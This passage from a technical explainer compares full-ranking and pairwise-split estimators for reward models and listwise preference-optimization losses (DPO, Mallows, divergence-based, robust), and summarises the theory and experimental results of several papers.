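with $\gamma_{\text{full}} = e^{-4LB}$ and $\gamma_{\text{split}} = 1/(2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB})$. Each theorem also shows that a pessimistic policy built on the estimate loses at most the error bound times the coverage term from the pairwise case.

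On these bounds alone, splitting looks far better. The factor $K^4$ inside the square root multiplies the full-ranking bound by $K^2$, which is 16 for rankings of four and 81 for rankings of nine. The $\gamma$ terms contribute another factor of nearly six when $LB=1$.

Theorem 4.3 points the other way. As $n$ grows, both errors approach a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta^*)\to\mathcal N(0,\,\mathcal I^{-1}),\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_{\text{split}}-\theta^*)\to\mathcal N(0,\,H^{-1}JH^{-1}).$$

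Here $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information in one ranking, $H$ is the average curvature of the split loss, and $J$ is the covariance of its gradient across rankings. If the pairs were independent, $J$ would equal $H$ and the variance would reduce to $H^{-1}$. The full-ranking estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for the Plackett–Luce model, and by a classical result its asymptotic variance is no larger than that of any split estimator.

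The theorems don't conflict, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, and a loose proof gives a high bound even when the actual error is small. Zhu and colleagues write that the $K^4$ likely comes from a loose analysis of the full-ranking estimator. They had little reason to tighten it, since they assume that $K$ stays small. Neither bound falls as $K$ grows, so neither shows any benefit from having a labeller rank nine replies instead of comparing two. Theorem 4.3 gives the exact limit of the error, but only for large $n$, so splitting might still do better on a small dataset.

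### How much precision splitting loses

Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation with rankings of four and of nine options, the smallest and largest sizes used for InstructGPT. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500. Both estimators converged. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for rankings of nine. They plotted the errors but did not report the values.

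When the options are nearly equal, the split loss pushes each option's score by its distance from the middle rank. This push has variance $(K^2-1)/12$, whereas it would have variance $(K-1)/4$ if the pairs were independent. The ratio is $(K+1)/3$, so the true standard errors are about $\sqrt{(K+1)/3}$ times those calculated by assuming independence. The table gives the number of separate pairwise answers each ranking is worth, as in the comparison of question formats.

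| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full-ranking estimator | Worth with the split estimator | True standard error divided by the one that assumes independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.10 | 6.43 | 1.53 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.83 |

Splitting thus wastes about 6% of the rankings when $K$ is four and 12% when $K$ is nine. The loss never exceeds 25%, even for very long rankings. This pattern agrees with the simulation, though the simulated options were often far from equal.

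When the rewards are unequal, for example 2, 1 and 0, splitting wastes about 0.5% of the data when estimating the gap between the top two options, 5% for the gap between the top and bottom options, and 9% for the gap between the bottom two. A project that mainly needs to recognize the best response therefore loses very little.

### When splitting is the safer choice

The split estimator only requires the model to give the right probability for each pair, while the full-ranking estimator requires the whole distribution of rankings to be right. Theorem 4.3 leaves out this advantage of the split estimator because it assumes that the Plackett–Luce model is correct.

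Suppose a labeller ranks replies from the bottom up, picking the worst reply and then the worst of those left, where the probability of picking a reply is proportional to $e^{-r}$. Every pair still follows Bradley–Terry with the same rewards, so the split estimator converges to the true reward gaps. But the probabilities of whole rankings change. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the order A, C, B now has probability 0.216 and B, A, C has probability 0.179, whereas the earlier table has these two values swapped. A full-ranking estimator that assumes best-first choices converges to a gap of about 0.9 between B and C instead of the true gap of 1, so collecting more rankings does not remove the error.

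An error of 0.1 is small, and real labellers may depart from the model in ways that also distort the pairs, which would make both estimators unreliable. Still, splitting short rankings into pairs wastes only a few per cent of the data, and that loss may be acceptable because it avoids having to know how the labeller arrived at the order.

### Does the error fall as rankings get longer?

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) gives bounds that improve with longer rankings, unlike those of Zhu and colleagues. In each round, the learner receives a random prompt $x$ and chooses a set $S_t$ of up to $K$ responses from $N$ candidates for the labeller to rank. The labeller's ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model with a linear reward. After $T$ rounds, the learner outputs the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

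Their algorithm, M-AUPO, chooses the set whose members' differences are the most uncertain on average. In the version that uses the split loss, it scores a set $S$ by

$$f_t(S) = \frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{a,a'\in S}\sigma'(\hat z_{a,a'})\,\big\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')\big\|^2_{H_t^{-1}},$$

where $\hat z_{a,a'}$ is the estimated reward gap and $H_t$ is a matrix that accumulates the information from earlier rounds. A pair adds a lot to the score if its outcome is hard to predict and its features differ in a direction that earlier questions have hardly tested. M-AUPO starts with the best-scoring pair and adds one response at a time. It stops at $K$ responses or when every further addition would lower the score.

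After each answer, M-AUPO updates the weights with *online mirror descent*, which takes a small step for each place or each pair in the new ranking. The cost of a round stays constant, whereas a full maximum likelihood fit has to revisit all the earlier rankings. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss in reward compared with the best policy is at most of order

$$\frac dT\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1{|S_t|}}$$

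plus a term that shrinks faster as $T$ grows. If every set has $K$ responses, this main term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$, so going from two responses to eight halves it, as would asking four times as many questions. The saving of a factor of $K$ in questions is the same as the one Saha and Gopalan found for full rankings of separate options. Lee and colleagues also removed from the main term the factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, which in Zhu and colleagues' bounds enters through $\gamma$.

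The exponential factor remains in the other term, which is of order $d^2K^4e^{6B}/T$ for the full-ranking loss and $d^2e^{6B}/T$ for the split loss. With $d=5$, $K=5$ and $B=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term exceeds this one only after about 20 million rounds for the split loss and about eight trillion for the full-ranking loss. The theorem therefore shows that longer rankings help eventually, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit in a dataset of ordinary size.

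Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can have a worst-case loss below the order of $d/(K\sqrt T)$. This lower bound is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt K$. The upper bound looks closer to the truth, at least for nearly equal options, because the Fisher information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to $K$, so the standard error falls like $1/\sqrt K$.

### Why splitting won in Lee and colleagues' experiments

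Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 prompts, 100 candidate responses and five features, and averaged the results of 20 runs. With either loss, M-AUPO did better as the rankings grew from two responses to ten. After 200 rounds with rankings of five, its policy fell short of the best policy by about 0.04 with the full-ranking loss and 0.02 with the split loss. The three competing methods all fell short by at least 0.07.

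This result differs from the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, which favoured the full-ranking estimator. That simulation gave both estimators the same kind of data, while M-AUPO used each loss to choose the questions as well as to fit the answers. With the full-ranking loss, the score of a set is an average over all the orders in which the labeller might rank it, and the program has to approximate that average. The split score needs no approximation, and Lee and colleagues attribute the better result to this. The competing methods also did about 0.01 better with splitting, but a difference of that size is probably noise, because one of them shows the labeller only pairs, for which the two losses are identical.

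The gain in speed also comes from choosing the questions. Splitting makes updating the weights slower, because a ranking has more pairs than positions. The update takes time of order $K^3d^3$ per round instead of $K^2d^3$. Someone who already has a dataset of rankings has no questions to choose, so they get neither advantage.

Lee and colleagues also tested the split version on two collections of real questions and answers, TREC Deep Learning with 100 candidate answers per question and NECTAR with seven. They took 5,000 prompts from each and used 2,048 features from a small language model. Longer rankings again gave better policies, up to seven answers. After 20,000 rounds with rankings of three, M-AUPO's rescaled loss was 0.22 on TREC and 0.17 on NECTAR, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for the best competitor. The rankings came from another reward model, which served as the truth, rather than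 from people.

### A test with rankings from a vision-language model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two estimators on rankings from an AI model rather than a known formula. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranked sets of three, four or five camera images by how close each was to the goal. It ranked four sets after each of 182 training episodes, or about 728 sets per run. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with the full-ranking estimator first and the split estimator second.

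| Images per ranking | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
| 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |

The split estimator has the higher average in six of the nine comparisons. The largest relative difference, on the button task with five images, favours the full-ranking estimator. Its p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.405 when Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, so none of the differences is statistically significant. With five runs per cell and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, the experiment could not have detected the 4 to 8% loss of precision that the calculation for nearly equal options predicts for rankings of this length.

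Longer rankings did not clearly help either. When the model compared four pairs of images per episode instead, the success rates were 89%, 39% and 38%, about the same as with rankings. The prompt required a complete order even if the differences were subtle, so the model may have guessed many of the lower places. The content of the images seems to have mattered far more than the loss function. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per episode and the full-ranking estimator, success rose from 27% with random images to 93% with images from different stages of the task. That test had only three runs per condition, but the difference is much larger than any in the table.

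### Choosing an estimator

For most projects, the choice of estimator matters less than the quality of the rankings, and fitting both estimators takes little work once the data exist.

1. Set aside some prompts for testing, with all their responses. Pairs from one ranking must not end up on both sides of the division, because a model that has seen A beat B and B beat C can get A against C right without having learned anything general.
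2. Fit both estimators to the same training rankings, and keep all the responses to a prompt in one batch.
3. Compare them on the held-out prompts by the log-likelihood of individual pairs. The losses themselves are not comparable, since one adds up places and the other adds up pairs.
4. If the two reward functions agree, use the full-ranking estimator, which is slightly more precise. If they disagree by more than chance, the Plackett–Luce model probably does not describe the rankings, and the split estimator is the better default while someone finds out why.
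5. If an algorithm also chooses the questions, as M-AUPO does, start with the split loss.

One can judge whether a disagreement between the two estimators is due to chance by resampling whole rankings with replacement, refitting both estimators each time, and seeing how much the difference between them varies. For a large network, this is practical only if each refit is limited to the last layer.

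### Signs of a bad fit

The most likely fault of the split estimator is that its reported standard errors are too small. Software that receives 36 pairs from a ranking of nine will normally count them as 36 independent answers. When the options are nearly equal, the pairs carry only as much information as about 11 independent answers, so the standard errors should be 1.83 times as large. Computing the variance from whole rankings, either with the formula $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$ or by resampling, corrects this. The same mistake can make a pessimistic policy's penalty for poorly tested behaviour too small. In Zhu and colleagues' bound for the split estimator, $n$ is the number of rankings, and entering the number of pairs instead makes the penalty in this example six times smaller than their theorem requires.

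A reward model can also be overconfident about individual responses. For example, its fitted reward gaps are too large if it predicts a 90% chance of winning for responses that win only 75% of the time in held-out pairs. This can happen when a flexible network sees the same responses many times, as in OpenAI's first attempt with shuffled pairs. Dependence between pairs does not cause it by itself, because the split estimator converges to the right gaps. A held-out loss that starts to rise during the first pass through the data is an early warning. Training for fewer steps or penalizing large rewards usually helps.

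Checking the reward model's fit at each place in the ranking can show where the ranking stops being informative. At each place, the model gives a probability that the remaining response with the highest reward will be ranked next. The check compares the average of this probability with how often that response was ranked next. If the model predicts the top two places well but does no better than chance further down, the labellers were probably guessing at the lower places, and the fit should use only the top ones.

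## Training a policy directly on rankings, and handling wrong rankings

Direct preference optimization (DPO) extends from pairs to rankings. The reward that a policy $\pi_\theta$ implies has one part that differs between responses to the same prompt:

$$g_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The other part depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every fraction in the Plackett–Luce probability, as it did for pairs. The negative logarithm of what remains is the *listwise DPO* loss:

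$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{\exp g_\theta(x,y_{(j)})}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}\exp g_\theta(x,y_{(k)})}.$$

With two responses, only the first place contributes to the loss. Dividing the top and bottom of its fraction by $\exp g_\theta(x,y_{(1)})$ turns the loss into $-\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y_{(1)})-g_\theta(x,y_{(2)})\big)$, which is the ordinary DPO loss.

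Training usually starts from the reference model, so every score $g_\theta$ is zero and all $K!$ orders are equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 between the scores of two responses means that their relative probability has changed by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this, since making each token (word piece) in a 200-token response 5% more likely has almost the same effect.

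### When only the best response is known

If the evaluator names only a winner $y_w$ from a set $S$, the loss keeps the first fraction and drops the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\frac{\exp g_\theta(x,y_w)}{\sum_{y\in S}\exp g_\theta(x,y)}.$$

When five responses have equal scores, the gradient pushes the winner up by 4/5 and each loser down by 1/5. Once the scores differ, the gradient pushes down the highest-scoring losers most, since they are the most likely to be ranked above the winner.

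Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, use this loss to train language models on instructions with many constraints. A language model writes one response to the full instruction and several to altered versions, for instance without the request for an encouraging tone. The response to the full instruction counts as the winner, and nobody has to rank the others. The loss is equivalent to InfoNCE, a standard loss for training a network to pick a matching item out of a set of mismatched ones, and the paper uses this equivalence to argue that more bad responses give a stronger training signal. But because the same response always wins, the labels contain no disagreement to limit how far apart the scores move, so the amount of training has to limit it.

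### Mallows models

Under Plackett–Luce, an evaluator's choices depend on the size of the reward gaps, whereas a *Mallows model* uses only order. It has a central ranking and a dispersion $\phi$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of a ranking at distance $d$ from the central one is proportional to $\phi^d$.

For most definitions of distance, the probability that a given option wins is hard to calculate because it is a sum over all rankings. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, use a distance called the reverse major index, which gives a short formula. If $d_i$ options in the set are above option $i$ in the central ranking, then

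$$P(i\mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, the better of two options wins with probability 2/3, however much better it is. Among three options, the best wins with probability 4/7, the second-best with 2/7 and the worst with 1/7.

To train a policy on winners, Tang and Feng minimize

$$-\log\phi(x)\sum_{y\in S\setminus\{y_w\}}\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y)-g_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

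The sum is a smoothed count of the losers that score above the winner. The factor in front gives more weight to prompts on which preferences vary little, and Tang and Feng estimate it with an entropy-based measure.

The Mallows loss responds weakly to labels that strongly contradict the policy's scores, while DPO responds strongly to them. Suppose the policy scores the labelled loser 3 points above the winner. Leaving out $\beta$ and the factor $-\log\phi(x)$, the gradient with respect to the score gap has size 0.95 under DPO, compared with 0.5 for a pair with equal scores. Under the Mallows loss it is 0.045, compared with 0.25 for equal scores. If the label is wrong, it therefore does little harm under the Mallows loss, but if the policy is wrong, the mistake is slow to correct.

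### Does the gain come from the loss or from the labels?

Tang and Feng tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They generated several responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection, and ranked them with a reward model. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. Judges tend to favour long answers, so a length-controlled win rate adjusts for this. Arena-Hard uses 500 technical problems. The table gives win rates in per cent.

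| Labels | Loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Pairs | Mallows | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Best of five | Plackett–Luce | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Best of five | Mallows | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Top two of five | DPO on all implied pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Top two of five | Plackett–Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
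| Top two of five | Mallows | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

With pairs alone, changing from DPO to the Mallows loss raises the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points. Richer labels then add 4.3 points, so about two thirds of the best method's improvement over DPO comes from the loss and one third from the labels. With Plackett–Luce, going from pairs to the best of five adds 7.8 points, and naming second place as well adds nothing.

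Much of the improvement may also come from longer answers. The best method beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval win rate but by only 0.7 after the length adjustment. Its lead on Arena-Hard is 4.6 points. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO is ahead after the length adjustment, 58.0% to 55.6%, while on Mistral-7B the Mallows loss is ahead by 6 points. The abstract's claim of consistent gains is therefore better supported by the raw win rates than by the length-adjusted ones.

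In the rows for the top two of five, the listwise loss has a win rate 9 points higher than splitting does on the same labels. Lost statistical precision can't explain this gap, because splitting short rankings should waste only a few per cent of the data. The split version even did worse than DPO on single pairs, which contain less information. A training problem is more likely, perhaps the overfitting that OpenAI found when it shuffled pairs from the same ranking into one dataset.

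Ranking more of the same five responses made little difference. With the Mallows loss, the AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% when only the winner was labelled, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full order, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart and that ranking them adds noise. Training took 2.3 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with sets of five, regardless of how many were ranked.

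### Separating good responses from bad ones

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, build one distribution of good responses and one of bad responses from the ranked lists, then train the policy to tell the two apart. They don't use a probability model of the ranking. They measure the separation with an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The family includes the KL divergence and total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event.

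A response in place $i$ enters the good distribution with weight proportional to $K-i$. Each response below it then enters the bad distribution, with more weight the further down it is. For five responses the weights are:

| Place | Weight as good | Weight as bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
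| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

With total variation, the loss is half the sum of $-(\text{difference})\times\sigma(g_\theta)$ over the five responses. Training therefore raises the scores of the first three responses and lowers those of the last two, without directly comparing any two scores. Haldar and colleagues prove that at the optimum, a better response never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one. This guarantee is weak for total variation because it allows ties, and the optimum gives the same unlimited reward to every response above some cut-off.

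Haldar and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and collected five responses to each from models chosen to differ in strength. They scored the responses with a reward model and kept only prompts on which all neighbouring scores differed by at least 0.5. This left 1,675 training prompts. The table gives the average rank correlation between the trained model's order and the reward model's order on test prompts, for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model.

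| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Listwise DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The comparison of the two DPO versions isolates the effect of the listwise loss well, because each update used either 16 rankings of five or the same number of pairs as those rankings contain, 160. The gain from the listwise loss was between 0.005 and 0.014, much less than the further gain from the divergence losses.

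The divergence losses also did better when the models wrote their own answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with total variation beat its untrained version 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the Mallows loss and 57% for listwise DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B the three figures were 55%, 51% and 49%. All methods used the same learning rate and value of $\beta$, so some of the difference may arise because these settings suit some losses better than others. The filtering also removed the near-ties that make real rankings unreliable.

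### More labels for a robot

Katkuri and colleagues used a vision-language model's rankings to train the robot arm, but they fitted a reward model instead of training the policy directly on the rankings. The number of labels also mattered more than the loss here. On the drawer task with three images per ranking, cutting the rankings from four per episode to one reduced the success rate from 74% to 49% with the full-ranking loss and from 83% to 55% with the split loss. Even these differences are uncertain, because single runs with one ranking per episode ranged from 0% to 100%.

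The smaller budget used 182 calls to the vision-language model per run. RL-VLM-F, an established pairwise method, reached 92% but used 1,456 calls because the model must write an analysis of each pair before labelling it.

A policy trained on the simulator's true reward succeeded 86% of the time on the drawer, 100% on the door and 88% on the button. Policies trained on the best learned rewards matched it on the drawer but reached only 54% on the door and 45% on the button. Neither the full-ranking loss nor the split loss closed those gaps, which suggests that the labels or the choice of images limited the robot's performance. The model that gives the labels also matters, since the robot never succeeded at a reaching task in preliminary trials with labels from a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

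### A near-duplicate changes the result

Better labels can't correct a model's wrong assumptions about how people choose. Suppose people are evenly split between replies A and B, and someone adds A′, which differs from A by a few words. People who prefer A now pick A or A′ at random, so each comes first a quarter of the time, while B still comes first half the time. Adding A′ has changed the odds between A and B from 1:1 to 1:2, which independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out.

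The error depends on the loss. Training on winners alone gives B a reward $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ above A's. People who see A and A′ as almost identical rank them next to each other, so B is always first or last. Fitting Plackett–Luce to these full rankings produces an error in the opposite direction, with B about 0.25 below A. Splitting the rankings into pairs correctly gives a gap of zero, because A still beats B half the time.

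The policy amplifies these errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/0.1}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. An error of 0.69 in the gap makes B about 1,000 times more likely relative to A than in the reference model, although people like the two equally.

Language-model data are prone to this problem because the candidates often come from the same model. The simplest remedy is to remove near-copies before anyone ranks the list. A nested logit model, which lets similar options share part of their random error, would also help. It could fit into Tang and Feng's framework, though they tested only the Plackett–Luce and Mallows losses.

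Their Mallows model doesn't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it still handles copies badly. With $\phi = 0.5$ and A ahead of B in the central ranking, B ranks first with probability 1/3. Adding A′, a copy of A, between them lowers that probability to 1/7.

### Rankings from people with different tastes

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer shorter replies and rank the replies short, medium, long, from best to worst. The other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Nobody makes a mistake, but a single reward function cannot describe both groups. The table shows the rewards each estimator gives with plenty of data, when the long reply's reward is set to zero.

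| Estimator | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 0.41 | falls without limit | 0 |
| Full ranking | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Split into pairs | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0 |

The medium reply is everyone's second choice, so it never comes first and gets the worst possible score when the estimator uses only the winners. It ties for the best score when the estimator uses full rankings. None of the three results shows that there are two groups, so it makes sense to record who gave each ranking and check whether labellers fall into groups.

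With three groups, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the groups are equally large, every estimator in the table gives all three replies the same reward, and the policy treats strong preferences as indifference. Haldar and colleagues list such cycles and inconsistent rankings from AI judges among the difficulties of ranked data.

### The order in which responses appear

An AI judge or a tired person may favour whatever comes first in the list. If this adds 0.5 to the reward of the response shown first, that response will beat an equally good one 62% of the time. If the software always shows one model's response first, the estimator adds the extra 0.5 to that model's reward, and collecting more data in the same order will not correct the error.

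Shuffling the order of the responses removes most of the bias. The order then helps a response that is better by 1 in only half of its comparisons and hurts it in the rest, so it wins 72% overall. The fitted gap is 0.94, which is in the right direction but slightly too small. Asking for some rankings twice, with the responses in different orders, shows how strong the bias is.

### When a preference is almost certain

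Even if the model is right, small errors in some probabilities can cause large errors in others. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses a case with three options where the data include comparisons of $i$ with $k$ and $k$ with $j$, but never $i$ with $j$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of $i$ over $j$ are the odds of $i$ over $k$ times the odds of $k$ over $j$.

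Suppose $i$ beats $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ beats $j$ 2% of the time. The odds are 99 and 1/49, so $i$ should beat $j$ with odds of about 2, or 67% of the time. If the first probability is 98.01%, the prediction drops to 50%. If it is 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print about 96% for this last case, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

In general, a small change in $p_{ik}$ changes $p_{ij}$ by

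$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}$$

times as much. The ratio is about 22 in this example. It is large when the observed comparison is nearly certain and the predicted one is not. Data rarely determine such probabilities well enough. Among 100 comparisons, one would expect two losses at 98% and almost none at 99.99%, and the sample could easily contain none in either case.

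Xu and Kankanhalli tested this in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of their comparisons, and the share in which the second was preferred to the third varied from 0 to 100%. The data never compared the first with the third. A fairly small change in the data moved the trained model from almost never preferring the first to the third to almost always preferring it. Not every jump occurred where the formula predicts high sensitivity, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimization are the cause.

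They also prove that the Plackett–Luce model with more than two options is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry. They measure sensitivity as the share of possible probability values at which one probability changes more than $M$ times as fast as another. At $M=2$, this share is 7.4% for Bradley–Terry and less than 4.2% for Plackett–Luce.

The practical benefit is less clear than the theorem suggests, because the theorem compares the probability that one option beats another under Bradley–Terry with the probability of an entire ranking under Plackett–Luce. Given the same rewards, the two models make the same prediction for any pair, so their pairwise predictions are equally sensitive to an error in those rewards. The experiment used only pairwise data, so it can't settle whether there is a practical benefit. A clearer advantage of longer lists is that an evaluator who ranks $i$, $j$ and $k$ together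 compares $i$ with $j$ directly.

For general-purpose models, Xu and Kankanhalli suggest weakening near-certain preferences. They consider the loss of robustness from such preferences more acceptable in a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain.

### Training against a possibly wrong ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, propose a loss that does weaken them. They keep the prompt and the list of responses fixed and treat only the ranking as uncertain. The recorded ranking keeps at least a share $1-\rho$ of the probability, and the remaining $\rho$ may go to whichever ranking is worst for the current policy. If $\ell(\tau)$ is the listwise DPO loss for ranking $\tau$ and $\tau^*$ is the recorded one, the robust loss is

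$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\tau^*) + \rho\max_\tau \ell(\tau).$$

Finding the worst ranking looks expensive, since ten responses have over 3.6 million orders. But the worst ranking is always the one that lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. Summing over all places, including the last, the loss is

$$\ell(\tau) = -\sum_{i=1}^K g_{\tau(i)} + \sum_{i=1}^K\log\sum_{j=i}^K \exp g_{\tau(j)}.$$

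The first sum is the same for every order. In the second, each logarithm covers the responses not yet placed. Placing the low scores first keeps the high scores in these logarithms the longest and makes every logarithm as large as possible, so sorting the scores from lowest to highest is enough to find the worst ranking. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the worst ranking is C, B, A, the least likely order in the earlier Plackett–Luce table.

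With two responses and $\rho = 0.05$, the loss for a single label is lowest when the preferred response has a 95% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. Widening the gap further increases the loss, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Under the robust loss, a wrong label still has its full effect while the policy ranks the responses in exactly the opposite order, because the recorded ranking is then the worst case and the robust loss equals the ordinary loss. The Mallows loss has only a weak gradient at such a point. The robust loss helps later, by limiting how closely training fits the recorded ranking once the policy's own ranking has started to match it.

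Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback rankings of four responses and corrupted some of these rankings. They either swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, on clean test rankings, with the smaller model's result first.

| Training labels | Listwise DPO | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
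|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.288 / 0.362 | 0.276 / 0.347 | 0.284 / 0.340 |
| Close neighbours swapped in every list | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.262 / 0.327 | 0.246 / 0.319 |
| Wrong first place in 40% of lists | 0.243 / 0.321 | 0.251 / 0.329 | 0.236 / 0.293 |
| Wrong first place in every list | 0.119 / 0.103 | 0.154 / 0.146 | 0.116 / 0.076 |

On clean labels, robustness with $\rho = 0.05$ lowers the correlation by 0.012 to 0.015, so the larger model orders about 67.4% of pairs correctly instead of 68.1%. The gains under mild corruption are about as small and may be due to chance. The gains are larger when every list has the wrong response in first place, but both models still lose more than two fifths of their clean-label correlation.

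Doubling $\rho$ to 0.10 removes most of the benefit. Across the corrupted conditions, including one in which 40% of lists had swapped neighbours, the higher value did worse than plain listwise DPO in seven of eight cases. The right setting depends on how wrong the labels are, so choosing it requires some carefully checked rankings.

Wu and colleagues also tested a setting where the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model ranks them. Ranking four responses per prompt instead of two did not help by itself. GPT-4 preferred the larger model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 25.0% of the time with two and 23.8% with four. At $\rho = 0.05$, these figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%, so most of the improvement was already there with pairs, and ranking four responses added about one percentage point.

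## Modelling evaluators who cannot separate close options

The robust loss treats all wrong labels alike, but evaluators make mistakes for different reasons, which determine what kind of data can correct them. A *constant-error evaluator* picks the worse option one time in ten, however different the two options are. A *Bradley–Terry evaluator* makes more mistakes as the options get closer in reward. A *threshold evaluator* always picks the better option when the reward gap is large enough, and otherwise cannot tell the two apart. The table shows how often each evaluator picks the better option when it must choose one, with the threshold at a reward gap of 1.

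| Reward gap | Constant error | Bradley–Terry | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 98% | 100% |

If we ask the constant-error evaluator the same question five times and take the majority answer, we get the right order 99% of the time, but we learn nothing about the size of the gap. We can estimate the size from Bradley–Terry answers, though a close pair requires a great many of them. With the threshold evaluator, repeating a question about a close pair never helps.

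### Why indifference is not equality

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced the *semiorder* in 1956 to describe evaluators who cannot separate close options. Each option $x$ has a value $u(x)$, and the evaluator prefers $x$ to $y$ only if $u(x) > u(y) + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference the evaluator fails to notice. If neither value exceeds the other by more than $\delta$, the evaluator is indifferent.

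Suppose replies A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the threshold is 1. The evaluator calls A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but prefers C to A because their rewards differ by 1.2. In a semiorder, preference is transitive but indifference is not, because two unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one. Treating each tie as an equation would give all three replies the same reward, which contradicts the evaluator's preference for C over A. Chaining ties together is therefore an unreliable way to fill in missing labels.

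The ties are still informative. C beats A but ties with B, so B must be better than A. B only ties with A, whereas C beats it, so C must be better than B. The three answers therefore determine the whole order, even though two are ties. If the learner discards the ties, only "C beats A" is left, and B could be anywhere in the order.

### Two formulas for ties

Real evaluators don't have perfectly sharp thresholds, so statistical models give each answer a probability. The two standard models both extend Bradley–Terry. Write $w_i = e^{r_i}$ for an option's exponentiated reward, as in the Plackett–Luce model. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 is

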